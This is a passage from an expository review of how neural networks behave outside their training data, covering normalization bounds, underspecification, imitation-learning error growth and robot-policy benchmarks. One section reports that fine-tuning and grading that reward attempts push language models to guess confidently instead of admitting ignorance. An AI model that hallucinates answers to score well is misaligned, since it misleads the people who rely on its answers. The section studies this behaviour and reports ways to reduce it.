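Like the proof of Xu and colleagues' theorem on straight lines, this proof uses the neural tangent kernel, Θ(x, x′). Without normalization, Θ(x, x) grows without limit as x moves away from the origin, but normalization keeps it below some constant C. The kernel adds up contributions from all the weights. Weights after the normalization layer receive activations of a fixed size, so their contribution can't grow. Weights before it receive activations that grow with x, but the normalization divides their effect on the output by σ, which grows at the same rate.

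The rest takes a few lines. The average output of the trained network is again f(x) = φ(x)·β, with φ(x) the kernel's features and β the shortest coefficients that fit the n training labels. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so

|f(x)| ≤ |φ(x)| · |β|.

The length of φ(x) is the square root of Θ(x, x), which is at most √C. For the length of β, let K be the n × n matrix of similarities between training points, with smallest eigenvalue L > 0, and let y be the vector of labels. The shortest coefficients that fit the labels satisfy |β|² = yᵀK⁻¹y. Since the largest eigenvalue of K⁻¹ is 1/L, this is at most |y|²/L, and |y|² is at most n times the square of the largest label. Multiplying the two lengths gives

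|f(x)| ≤ max|y| · √(Cn/L).

Nothing on the right depends on x, so the bound holds at any distance from the data.

Ziomek and colleagues print a different formula, n·√(C·max|y|/L), which can't be correct in general. The trained network's average output is proportional to the labels, so doubling every label doubles the output but multiplies the printed bound by only √2. The printed bound can fail even with one training point. If the network normalizes immediately after its first linear layer, Θ(x, x) equals C for every input, so with one training point L also equals C. If that point's label is 4, the trained network outputs 4 there, but the printed bound is 2. The corrected bound is 4. The error comes from the proof in their appendix, where they misstate the length of the label vector and the size of the inverse matrix. Their main conclusion, that the output stays bounded, still holds after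 the correction.

The bound can be very loose because L is small when some training points are nearly identical under the kernel. With 10,000 training points and C/L = 100, the formula allows outputs up to 1,000 times the largest label. The bound also covers only the average over random starting weights in an infinitely wide network.

Finite networks behaved much better than this worst case. Ziomek and colleagues added layer normalization to the small ReLU networks they had trained on a sine wave, a line and a parabola. The output then levelled off quickly beyond the data, and placing the normalization before the first hidden layer, the last one or all of them made little difference. Levelling off was wrong for the line, which the network without normalization continued correctly.

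Normalization, which makes a network's outputs level off far from the training data, improved predictions on real data. In one experiment, networks were trained to predict a measure of structural difference for proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested on larger ones. All the networks explained about 60% of the variation among small proteins. Among large ones, the networks with normalization explained 50% and the network without it 31%. Normalization also improved age estimates for faces from ethnic groups that were missing from the training data.

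The guarantee depends on how gradient descent chooses the weights, as well as on the architecture. Ziomek and colleagues construct a normalized network that fits its training data as well as possible and still produces arbitrarily large outputs. They add two units with enormous constant values, one positive and one negative, to the layer before the normalization. These dominate σ, so the normalization divides every training input by practically the same number, and the next layer multiplies it back. The network then behaves as if it had no normalization until the input becomes comparable in size to the constants. The output of any one such network eventually levels off, but larger constants make its maximum as high as one likes.

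### Large inputs and unfamiliar inputs

Kang and colleagues also tested networks without normalization and found the same fading signal, so normalization can't be the cause of the return to an average answer. Normalization doesn't prevent the return either, because it fixes the length of an activation vector but not its direction, and a vector of normal length can still be poorly aligned with the next layer's weights.

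The conflict with linear growth mostly disappears once we distinguish how large an input is from which of its features are large. For example, a network might learn f(x₁, x₂) = 5 + x₁, where 5 is the average training label and x₂ is irrelevant. The inputs (100, 0) and (0, 100) are equally far from the origin, but the network outputs 105 for the first and the average, 5, for the second, because its output depends only on x₁.

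The theorems on straight lines and growing confidence concern inputs that move outwards along a ray without limit. Kang and colleagues tested images of ordinary brightness and unfamiliar kinds of text, and their theory covers only input vectors of length at most 1. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by 1,000 multiplies the output by 1,000, so even an unfamiliar input that produces a faint signal would produce an extreme output if scaled up far enough. A camera's limited brightness range rules this out, but a raw speed or voltage reading may have no such limit.

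Ziomek and colleagues suggest another link through the kernel. When inputs have very many dimensions and moderate size, the kernel of a ReLU network is nearly constant. The trained output is a weighted sum of kernel values, so it is nearly constant too. They add that their proof of explosive growth relies on conditions that rarely arise in high dimensions, because most pairs of training inputs are close to perpendicular.

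How a policy is likely to fail depends on what is new about the input. If a familiar quantity exceeds its training range, a plain ReLU network tends to continue the trend it learned, while a normalized network tends to level off at a value that may not be the average. If the input is of an unfamiliar kind but ordinary size, both networks tend to drift towards the average answer. But if the input happens to activate a learned feature, as noise may have activated a wrinkle feature in the face network, it can push either network's output away from the average.

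This does not settle what happens when the cheese moves to the middle of the maze. The image contains only familiar elements at familiar brightness, so there is no obvious reason for the signal to fade. A policy that had reverted completely to an average answer would choose among its moves with the same probabilities in every square, and so would navigate the maze poorly. The mouse ran competently to the corner, so it must have been responding to the walls.

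### Guessing in language models

Language models learn in two stages, which changes the average they fall back on. They get most of their knowledge from pretraining on a huge body of text, then learn how to respond from fine-tuning on a smaller set of examples. Some of the fine-tuning examples are unfamiliar, meaning they need facts the pretrained model lacks. The model can't learn the right answer to each of these from what it knows, but it can reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) hypothesize that the model falls back on this "blind guess" when a new question resembles the fine-tuning examples but is also unfamiliar. Under this hypothesis, the relevant average is over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, and the rest of the training data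 matters much less.

The team tested this with Llama 2 7B, an open Meta model with seven billion weights. They rated each question's unfamiliarity by how badly the pretrained model answered it, then varied only the target answers for unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. On multiple-choice questions with answers A to D, one version made each letter the target for a quarter of these examples, and the model's predictions for unfamiliar test questions approached 25% for each letter. In another version, half the targets were B and half were C, and the predictions moved towards B and C.

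On trivia questions, a model fine-tuned only on true answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar training examples had "I don't know" as their target, the model increasingly gave that reply instead. A control model that saw "I don't know" equally often, but not specifically on unfamiliar questions, gave the reply at about the same rate whether or not it was likely to know the answer. Teaching a model to hedge when it doesn't know the answer thus depends on pairing hedged replies with unfamiliar questions in training.

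Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern, with the reward deciding the default. A correct answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3. A random guess among four letters then earns

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75

on average. When abstaining also cost 3 points, guessing was the better bet, and the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining cost nothing, it increasingly abstained. This is close to what a designer of policies needs, since it shows a default action that follows from the reward and that one can work out beforehand.

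The same effect can corrupt the reward. Developers often use a reward model, a second network that scores answers, in place of human graders. Kang and colleagues found that a reward model rated unfamiliar answers as correct if all the unfamiliar examples in its training data were correct, and as false if they were all false. Overestimates did more harm than underestimates when a language model was trained on these scores. Language models trained with reward models designed to avoid overestimates wrote more factual biographies and plot summaries.

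Current models also have an incentive to guess. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, noted that grading without a penalty for wrong answers encourages models to attempt every question. Its AA-Omniscience test has 3,000 factual questions and measures accuracy separately from the "hallucination rate". *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* defines this rate as the share of wrong answers among all questions a model did not answer correctly, so a model that always admitted ignorance would have a rate of zero.

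A more accurate model does not necessarily guess less. In one set of results from late 2026, Artificial Analysis found the highest accuracy, 67%, in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort. Other models had the lowest hallucination rates: 1% in the very small MiniCPM5-1B, 12% in G9v3-3B and 13% in G9v3-39A5B.

These results fit the idea that training sets the default, but they don't test the mechanism Kang and colleagues propose. Testing it would require knowing which unfamiliar questions each company used in fine-tuning and how it scored admissions of ignorance. Leading models also reason at length before they answer, unlike Llama 2 7B in these experiments, and that reasoning may lead them to abstain.

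## When a network continues the underlying rule

Extrapolating in a straight line or falling back on an average answer gives wrong results on most tasks, but some networks stay accurate far outside their training data. This can happen because a network's features represent the new input much like inputs it was trained on, or because its architecture matches the process that produced the data.

### Leaving only a straight line to learn

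The shortest distance between two junctions on a map is not a linear function of the road lengths. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard way to compute it, works in rounds. If d[k][u] is the shortest distance from the start to junction u using at most k roads, and w(v, u) is the length of the road from v to u, then

d[k][u] = min over neighbours v of (d[k−1][v] + w(v, u)).

Suppose u has two neighbours. One is 5 km from the start and connected to u by a 4 km road, and the other is 7 km from the start and connected to u by a 1 km road. The routes through them are 9 km and 8 km long, so the distance to u is 8 km.

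Each round of the Bellman-Ford shortest-path algorithm adds pairs of numbers and then takes a minimum, and only the minimum is nonlinear. Xu and colleagues used this to explain the success of some graph neural networks. These networks store a few numbers for each node of a graph and repeatedly update them from the node's neighbours. A small ReLU network processes each neighbour, and a fixed operation combines the results. If that operation is a minimum, the small network only has to learn the sum, which is linear, and ReLU networks can continue a linear function correctly when their training data are varied enough. If the operation is addition, which is more common, the small network has to learn something nonlinear. On graphs with new sizes, shapes and edge lengths, networks that combined results with a minimum did well, while those that used addition did not. The choice mattered much less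 on graphs like those in training.

Variety in the data still matters. Xu and colleagues study an easier task, finding the largest number of connections that any node in a graph has. They prove that a very wide network with a built-in maximum learns the right function if the training graphs differ enough. Every node in a ring has two connections, so rings do not meet this condition, and networks trained on them made larger errors.

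A designer can also compute the nonlinear step in advance and include the result in the input. Xu and colleagues trained networks to predict how objects move under gravity, and the networks failed on unseen masses and distances. They then added an input for each pair of objects: the mass of one multiplied by its displacement from the other, divided by the cube of the distance between them. They had to know Newton's law of gravitation to choose this input, though its value can be computed from the masses and positions the network already had. Adding it left the network with little more than addition to learn, and the network extrapolated better.

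### Bringing new inputs into range

A pair of features (sin x, cos x) places every number on the same circle. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* measures how much this helps a network extrapolate. Two identical networks learned a sine wave between −π and π, one from x and the other from the pair. Both had an average error of 0.3% in that range. Between π and 3π, the error was 155.9% with x and still 0.3% with the pair. The error of TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of data, fell from 226.2% to 0.1% when it received the pair instead of x, with no change to its weights.

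The circle works because every new x lands on it near training examples. Logarithms shrink large numbers but do not bring them back into the training range. For example, Kepler's third law gives a planet's orbital period as a power of its distance from its star, so the logarithms of period and distance follow a straight line. The same study fitted models to planets that orbit within half the Earth–Sun distance and tested them on planets farther out. A neural network had an error of 79.0% with the raw numbers and 60.9% with their logarithms. Linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.8%, because it always continues in a straight line.

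Features that are almost right can fit the training range well and still extrapolate poorly. On an artificial periodic task, the correct features gave an error of 0.008 outside the training range, features with a frequency 10% too low gave 0.258, and raw inputs gave 0.554. Within the training range, the slightly wrong features had the lower error, 0.004 against 0.008. In a variant where four inputs interacted, supplying the correct features for only some of them was worse than supplying none. Networks that could learn the frequencies did not reliably find the right ones, although their weights could represent them.

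### A withheld case of a rule

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, tested whether a network can find a missing part of a rule that no designer has supplied. The network had to predict a cellular automaton, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once. In the main version, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Gray withheld one of the eight possible three-cell patterns at a time by ignoring the network's predictions wherever that pattern occurred in training.

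Suppose the withheld pattern is 111, which should give 1. The three patterns that differ from it by one cell, 110, 101 and 011, all give 0, so a method that predicts from similar examples will get 111 wrong. Gray proves this for several such methods, including nearest neighbours, Gaussian processes and decision trees, and all of them scored 0%.

The two-layer transformer was trained to predict four steps in succession, using its predicted probabilities from each step as the input to the next. A mistake on 111 puts a wrong value into the row, which can make the next prediction wrong for nearby cells, and training does penalise those later errors. A separate calculation confirmed that this indirect evidence is always enough to determine the missing output after two steps of the automaton, though never after one.

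After 50 passes through the training data, 8 of 80 runs had recovered the withheld case. Gray then used 220 passes for the patterns that had failed, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. Average accuracy on the withheld case was 71.5%, and the best runs reached 100%. In two of the networks that scored 100%, Gray extracted the computation and found the odd-number rule. The chain of predictions was essential. For a more complicated automaton with 8 of its 32 patterns withheld, accuracy was 96.7% with the chain and 63.1% when the network predicted a single step, which is about what always guessing the same answer would score.

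A second task used pairs of operations on whole numbers, with one pair missing from training. On the four pairs that Gray analysed in detail, network accuracy ranged from 28% to 73%. Nearest neighbours scored 0%, and the best similarity-based method scored 18%.

This result refutes the claim that transformers can only blend similar examples. It is weaker evidence about extrapolation, because the withheld pattern appeared in the networks' inputs and the training data determined the correct output for it. Gray's networks inferred that missing output from its consequences, and the data did not leave several rules open.

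### Straight lines on an unseen interval

Transformers can also fail to continue a rule as simple as a straight line. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) trained transformers to do regression from examples in the prompt, with no weight updates after training. Each prompt contains points from a new line, f(x) = ax + b, and the model has to predict the value at another x. Two points determine a line, so the prompt contains all the information needed.

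In one experiment, x was always between 0 and 1 in training. The model was accurate in that range, but its error rose sharply once x was between −1 and 0. These inputs are no larger in magnitude than those in training, and least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, would have been exact.

Naim and colleagues studied the failure in more detail by testing lines steeper and higher than those in training. When a and b stayed between −1 and 1, as in training, the mean squared error was 0.000009. It rose to 0.04 when their range doubled and to 27 when it was ten times as wide. Larger targets produce larger errors, but the error also rose as a share of the average squared target, from almost nothing to 65%.

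They offer two causes, but neither is a full explanation. The final normalization layer limits the output, but a model trained without this layer did no better, with an error of 36 on the widest range. The model's attention also narrowed to about two of the examples in the prompt when the new x was far outside the training range, but making the attention more even, either after training or throughout it, did not help.

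The failure on negative x resembles that of Xu and colleagues' ReLU networks, which did badly when some inputs took only positive values in training. Training on positive x alone does not push a network toward correct outputs for negative x. Training did push Gray's networks toward the right answer on the withheld pattern, because a wrong answer made later predictions worse. Broader training data also helped. When Naim and colleagues trained on inputs and coefficients between −5 and 5, the error on the widest range fell from 27 to 1.6.

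### Exactness as a criterion

Rocha and colleagues propose that, in all such cases, a system generalizes to an input outside its training distribution only if the representation it uses there is structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. They mean that the representation's parts and operations correspond to those of the process in a way that guarantees the two agree on every possible input. A function fitted to examples from one region has no such guarantee elsewhere, however accurate it is within that region.

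A network can continue the underlying rule only if its architecture can represent that rule exactly and the training data determine which of the representable functions is correct. A ReLU network can represent |x|, and it extrapolates with almost no error if the training data include the corner at zero. It can also represent a sawtooth wave with fifty teeth, but data from three teeth do not determine the other forty-seven.

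Rocha and colleagues add that in a system with several parts, an output is subject to the limits of every fitted part used to compute it. They tested this with the target 1/r², which depends only on the distance r from the origin. One group of networks computed r exactly and then applied a fitted function to it. Their error was 0.046 at unseen angles, about the same as on familiar data, but 4.88 at unseen distances, twice the error of ordinary networks. A reader could have predicted from the design that these networks would fail at unseen distances.

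The condition also predicts some of the results above. It correctly implies that a built-in minimum helps with shortest paths, although Xu and colleagues had already explained this. A network given logarithms should still fail on distant planets, because the logarithms for those planets lie outside the range it was fitted on.

The condition proposed by Rocha and colleagues is less informative about approximate success. The network with circular features only approximated a sine wave, yet its error far outside the training range was 0.3%. Rocha and colleagues can reply that the fitted part received only familiar values, and that their condition concerns exactness rather than accuracy. But a function that is exactly right everywhere must be the right function, so if the condition concerns only exactness, it is close to a definition. They also say that high accuracy on new inputs would not refute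 it. A counterexample would need exact agreement, with no decline, under a shift chosen by an adversary.

Approximate models can be useful well beyond their data. In *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026) fitted models to five physical systems, each on one side of a phase transition, and predicted their behaviour on the other side. Polynomials recovered the unseen phase in all five, including a liquid mixture whose energy is not a polynomial. The polynomials' errors grew as a power of the distance between the training data and the transition. Neural networks did worse on four of the systems, but on the fifth, a fluid heated from below, a neural network had the lowest error of any method.

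In the other experiments, the condition mostly redescribes the outcome. Gray shows that a transformer can represent the automaton's rule exactly, and two steps of data reveal the missing case, so Rocha and colleagues' condition permits success, but it does not predict that 13 of 60 runs would fail. Likewise, the regression transformer could be said to have learned an inexact method, but the evidence for this is its failure on negative x. The condition can rule out success when the architecture cannot express the process or the data do not reveal it, but it does not predict which function training will find when several are possible.

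### Many functions fit the same data

Underspecification means that several functions fit the training data equally well but differ elsewhere. The sine wave and its polynomial approximation are one example. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* proves a limit on how well any test can tell two such functions apart using noisy data from the training range. Let ε be the typical difference between the functions in that range, σ the standard deviation of the noise and n the number of examples. For at least one of the two functions, the test identifies it correctly with probability no higher than

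Φ(√n · ε / 2σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With ε = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and 100 examples, this is Φ(0.5), or 69%.

Chance events in training can decide which function a network learns. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences.

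McCoy and colleagues also used sentence pairs on which a shortcut fails. The shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Since guessing would score 50%, no run had learned the grammar well, but some relied on the shortcut every time. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that the networks that did better and the ones that relied on the shortcut lie in separate basins of the training loss, which means they settled on different kinds of solution.

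*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) finds the same split in a simpler setting, using models trained to classify strings of brackets from 200,000 examples. Two rules fit the training data: the brackets nest properly, or there are equally many opening and closing brackets. Some models learned the nesting rule and others learned the counting rule. On test strings that satisfy only the counting rule, such as ")(", a model that has learned nesting scores 100% and one that has learned counting scores 0%.

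McCoy and colleagues suggested that stronger built-in assumptions might reduce this variation, and later experiments support this. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) compares ordinary networks with equivariant ones, whose output rotates by the same angle as their input. A planner used each network in PushT, a task of pushing a T-shaped block into position. Across five training runs, the ordinary networks' errors were 4.5 to 15.2 degrees larger at unseen orientations than at familiar ones. For the equivariant networks, the difference was never more than 0.3 degrees, and in four runs they did slightly better at the unseen orientations.

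Good input features can have the same effect. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* tested tumour-detection networks on tissue images from a hospital absent from training. Their average score was 0.754 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, with a standard deviation of 0.059 between runs. After a correction for differences in how hospitals stain their samples, the average rose to 0.984 and the standard deviation fell to 0.001. Standardising each image's colours worked just as well as a correction based on the physics of the dye.

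### What selects among the fits

Architecture and input features had the clearest effects in these experiments. Where they leave several functions possible, training often favours a simple one, but what counts as simple depends on the available building blocks. Rocha and colleagues demonstrate this with a program that searches through formulas and gives each a score,

n · log(mean squared error) + k · log n,

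where n is the number of examples and k the number of adjustable numbers in the formula. Lower scores are better, so the program accepts a more complicated formula only if it fits sufficiently better. From points near the origin, the search recovered the true formula, sin(x² + y²), essentially without error. When they removed the sine from its building blocks, it returned a wrong formula that fitted less well.

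Under the true formula, 56.3% of the distant test points corresponded to values that the training data already covered, because a sine wave repeats. The formula was exact on these points. Ordinary networks were about as wrong on them as on the rest, and a detector based on distance from the training data flagged them all as unfamiliar.

Neural networks have no explicit list of building blocks, so it is harder to predict which function will be simple for them. Word overlap was evidently easier for BERT to use than grammar. How strongly a feature stands out in the input (its salience) may also matter, for instance when a maze agent could learn either the colour or the shape of its goal.

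The order of training can also matter. Naim and colleagues trained some models on polynomials of one degree after another, and errors on earlier degrees could rise again once training moved on to later ones. McCoy and colleagues changed the order of the examples and the classifier's starting weights together, so their results do not separate the effects of the two.

In Gray's experiments, accuracy on the withheld pattern stayed near zero during training until accuracy on the visible patterns passed about 85%, then rose sharply. A developer who stopped training before that point would have had a network that was right about most visible cases but wrong about the withheld pattern.

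When developers can collect a little data from just outside the training range, they can use it to choose among the fits. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* tests this on a sine wave with four candidate sets of features. Cross-validation, which holds out some of the training data as a check, picked the right set in 81.3% of trials. Checking against points just beyond the training range picked it every time. This second method requires that the right set is among the candidates and that developers know in which direction the new inputs will differ.

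## How small errors grow when a policy acts

The experiments so far mostly scored one output per input. A policy that acts also influences what it observes next. Suppose a car learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver who stays in the middle of the lane. If the car steers slightly too far left, its next camera image shows the road from further left. The recordings contain fewer images like this, so the next steering error is likely to be larger, and it carries the car further from the middle. Within seconds the car's inputs are out of distribution, even though the road hasn't changed.

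Imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions, is the simplest setting for studying how small errors grow. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note that it breaks the standard supervised learning assumption that inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, whatever the model outputs.

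### The square of the horizon

Suppose a task lasts T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the learner's action differs from the expert's with average probability ε in the states the expert visits. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the learner's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the argument is short. Until its first mistake, the learner does what the expert would do, so it visits the same states. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the learner's error rate in the states the expert reaches at that step. The demonstrations don't determine what the learner does after a mistake, so the proof assumes the worst, a cost of 1 in each of the T − t + 1 steps from then on. Over all steps, the extra cost is at most

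ε₁·T + ε₂·(T − 1) + … + ε_T·1 ≤ T·(ε₁ + … + ε_T) = T²ε.

With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100, which is the worst possible cost, so the bound guarantees nothing. A policy can reach that cost if it is always wrong at the first step and never wrong in the expert's later states, for an average error rate of 1%. If mistakes are instead independent and equally likely at every step, the policy has a 37% chance of finishing without one, and on average about 37 of the 100 steps fall at or after the first mistake.

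Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts a sequence one symbol at a time. Suppose it makes a mistake 1% of the time when it is given the correct previous symbol. When it is given its own previous output instead, the formula for this example gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 steps, compared with one if mistakes did not carry over.

### Training on the learner's own states

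Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). It first trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations. That policy then acts, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action they would have taken there. DAgger adds these labeled states to the data, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats. In the car example, the data soon include views from the edge of the lane, paired with the steering that leads back to the middle.

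Now let ε be the learner's error rate in the states it visits itself, and suppose one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The learner's extra cost is then at most uTε, which grows in proportion to the horizon T if u stays fixed. To prove this, start with the expert in control for all T steps and hand over to the learner one step at a time. Each handover changes one action, in a state the learner reached by itself, and the expert still finishes the task. It therefore adds at most u times the learner's error rate at that step, and all T handovers add at most uTε. With u = 3, a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the bound is 3 instead of 100.

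The improvement depends on u. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small. If a wrong action sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again. The guarantee that DAgger finds a good policy also assumes a strongly convex loss (roughly, a bowl shape with a single lowest point), which neural networks don't have. The error rate may be higher than before, because the policy has to handle a wider range of states. DAgger also needs an expert available throughout training and a safe place for the policy to make mistakes. Ross and colleagues used two video games, a kart race and Super Mario Bros., where it outperformed earlier methods.

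### Continuous actions

Counting mistakes makes sense when a policy chooses among a few moves. But a steering angle is a real number, and a learned policy almost never matches the expert's angle exactly. Its error rate is therefore nearly 100% however close it gets, which makes the T²ε bound useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) instead measures the size of the error and examines how much it can grow once the policy acts.

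The assumptions seem to favour the learner. The expert is deterministic and smooth, and the system is exponentially stable, meaning the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both under the expert's control and with no control. The learner has only the demonstrations and does not know how the system responds to actions. Its policy must be "simple", which means that it has no memory, its average action is a smooth function of the current state, and any randomness is the same in every state.

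Even so, errors can grow exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems in which a learner can use n demonstrations to reach a small error εₙ, up to a constant factor, in the expert's states. But for any method that returns a simple policy, there is at least one of these problems where the policy's error when it acts is at least a constant times 1.05^H·εₙ, where H is the horizon, until that error reaches a ceiling. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

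The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations but need different corrections. The state has two coordinates, and near the resting point the demonstrations show motion only along the second. Close to that point, a smooth policy responds to the first coordinate roughly in proportion, with a coefficient a that the demonstrations don't determine. In one version of the construction, each step multiplies an error in the first coordinate by 1.5 + a in system A and by a − 0.875 in system B. The error shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, so a must be between −2.5 and −0.5 for system A and between −0.125 and 1.875 for system B. No value meets both conditions, and even with the best compromise, a = −0.3125, the error grows by 19% per step in either system. At that rate, an error of 0.001 passes 1 after about 40 steps.

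Doing nothing would have been safe in both systems. System A is stable without control because its two coordinates push on each other. The expert's actions along the second coordinate cancel part of that push, and the expert compensates with a correction along the first coordinate that never appears in the demonstrations. A learner that copies the demonstrated actions cancels the same part of the push but has to guess the correction.

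This worst-case result proves that errors can grow exponentially even in a stable system, but it doesn't imply that they do in ordinary robot tasks. In simulations of the construction, the deployed policy's error rose during training even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random actions eventually outperformed every learned policy, because the stable system damps their effects.

Errors can grow more slowly when the policy isn't simple. Simchowitz and colleagues tested diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers, and found that they drifted less than ordinary imitation policies. Action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions before it uses a new observation, avoided the exponential growth. Within a chunk, the policy can't react to its own errors, and the system has time to damp them.

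Better data can also solve the problem. If the expert's states are spread out enough in every direction, even plain imitation keeps the policy's shortfall relative to the expert roughly proportional to the horizon. Adding random noise to the expert's actions can produce this spread if the actions can move the system in every direction. But if the system is unstable without control, no method that learns only from demonstrations can rule out exponential error growth, whatever kind of policy it uses.

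### Robot policies in changed scenes

Many robot policies are now vision-language-action models, which developers make by taking a model trained on images and text and training it to output arm movements. A common test for them is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Leading models succeed more than 95% of the time, but the test scenes are very close to the training scenes. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa et al., 2026) reports that in six of the ten tasks in one part of LIBERO, the target object is in the same place in all 50 starting states.

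*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven aspects of these tasks, one at a time. The table gives success rates in percent for three of the ten models it tested.

| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 94.2 | 97.1 |
| Camera viewpoint | 1.1 | 15.8 | 59.7 |
| Robot's starting pose | 4.1 | 6.6 | 37.2 |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8 | 61.0 | 81.5 |
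| Lighting | 4.4 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Background | 25.3 | 78.5 | 92.4 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 79.4 | 76.7 |
| Object layout | 31.6 | 70.4 | 77.1 |

Changing the starting pose is the most relevant to compounding error because, like an earlier mistake, it can put the arm in a position that the demonstrations never passed through.

Newer models do better overall, though their weak points differ. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0 falls from 96.75% on LIBERO to 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus, with its lowest scores on starting pose (60.77%) and camera viewpoint (65.67%). The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) falls from 98.2% to 87.8%, scoring 96.2% with new starting poses but only 60.9% with new camera views. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) drops to 9.8% when the camera moves. Comparisons between papers are rough, since *Kairos* (2026) lists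 61.0% for π0 under camera changes, while Fei and colleagues found 15.8%.

Part of the measured fragility also comes from the benchmark. Ide and colleagues found that in 85% of LIBERO-Plus test cases, the instructions contain added strings of numbers that describe how the case was changed. Removing these strings raised the success rates of two small models by up to 51.7 percentage points, but changed those of the other eight models by at most 8.2 points.

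Ide and colleagues then moved only the target object, by 4 to 12 centimetres, and kept the positions where a separate model usually succeeded. X-VLA fell from a standard score of 97.8% to 22.1% at the new positions, while π0.5, the successor to π0, fell only from 98.2% to 89.5%. After further training on a narrow set of demonstrations, π0.5 kept a perfect standard score on one task, but its success at the new positions dropped from 93.3% to 34.7%.

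The results for π0.5 also depend on chunk length. By default, it carries out 50 actions, or two and a half seconds of movement, between observations. It succeeded on 40.2% of the moved-object tests with this setting and 89.5% when it took a new observation after every ten actions. In a different simulator, however, every model configuration tested did worst with its shortest chunks. Chunking can stop a policy from amplifying its own errors, as in Simchowitz and colleagues' construction, but it also delays the response to anything unexpected.

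### Familiar movements, failed grasps

Success rates don't show how a policy fails. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that when an object had moved, policies kept reaching for its position in training. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still went to the bottle's usual position and closed on empty air. The policy seems to be replaying a memorised movement.

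Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined the failures more closely in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, after fixing an error in LIBERO-PRO's published code. The code gave policies the original instruction even when the test scored them on a changed one, so LIBERO-PRO's published scores for changed tasks are unreliable. The tests that only move objects are unaffected. With the corrected code, π0.5's average success rate was 96% both on unchanged tasks and with reworded instructions, but it fell to 27% when objects swapped places and 26% when the task itself changed. A second model, GR00T-N1.7, fell from 93% to 1% when objects swapped places.

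Chen and colleagues then labelled 381 attempts by π0.5 under changes chosen to expose such failures. In 69% of them, the robot followed a familiar behaviour, usually the one for the original task, sometimes the one for another task from training, and occasionally a mixture. In 27%, it did what the changed task required or came close. It moved with no recognisable aim in only 4%. A second person labelled 117 of the attempts and agreed in 91% of them on whether the behaviour was familiar.

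π0.5 usually followed the target when it moved by 10 centimetres, so the robot was not simply repeating fixed coordinates. In nine tests, the team put a different object in the target's usual place and then shifted that object by 10 centimetres. Each time, the arm smoothly tracked the wrong object to its new position. The policy seems to select a familiar task and then use the camera to carry it out. Chen and colleagues found further support for this when they replaced the internal state that guides the arm with one computed for another task. The arm then finished nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 attempts, compared with none of 200 control attempts.

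In these failures, unlike the drifting car's, the policy stays on a course much like those in its demonstrations but chooses the wrong one. A bound that adds up small deviations from the expert is of little use in such cases.

Other tests show robots getting stuck or failing to grasp objects. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) found unstable grasps and repetition loops in a robot arm's failed trials. In *WoVR* (2026), a real arm often tried repeatedly to pick up a banana without getting a firm hold. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) sorts failures into ten types, of which failed grasps were the most common. Another type is halting in the middle of a task.

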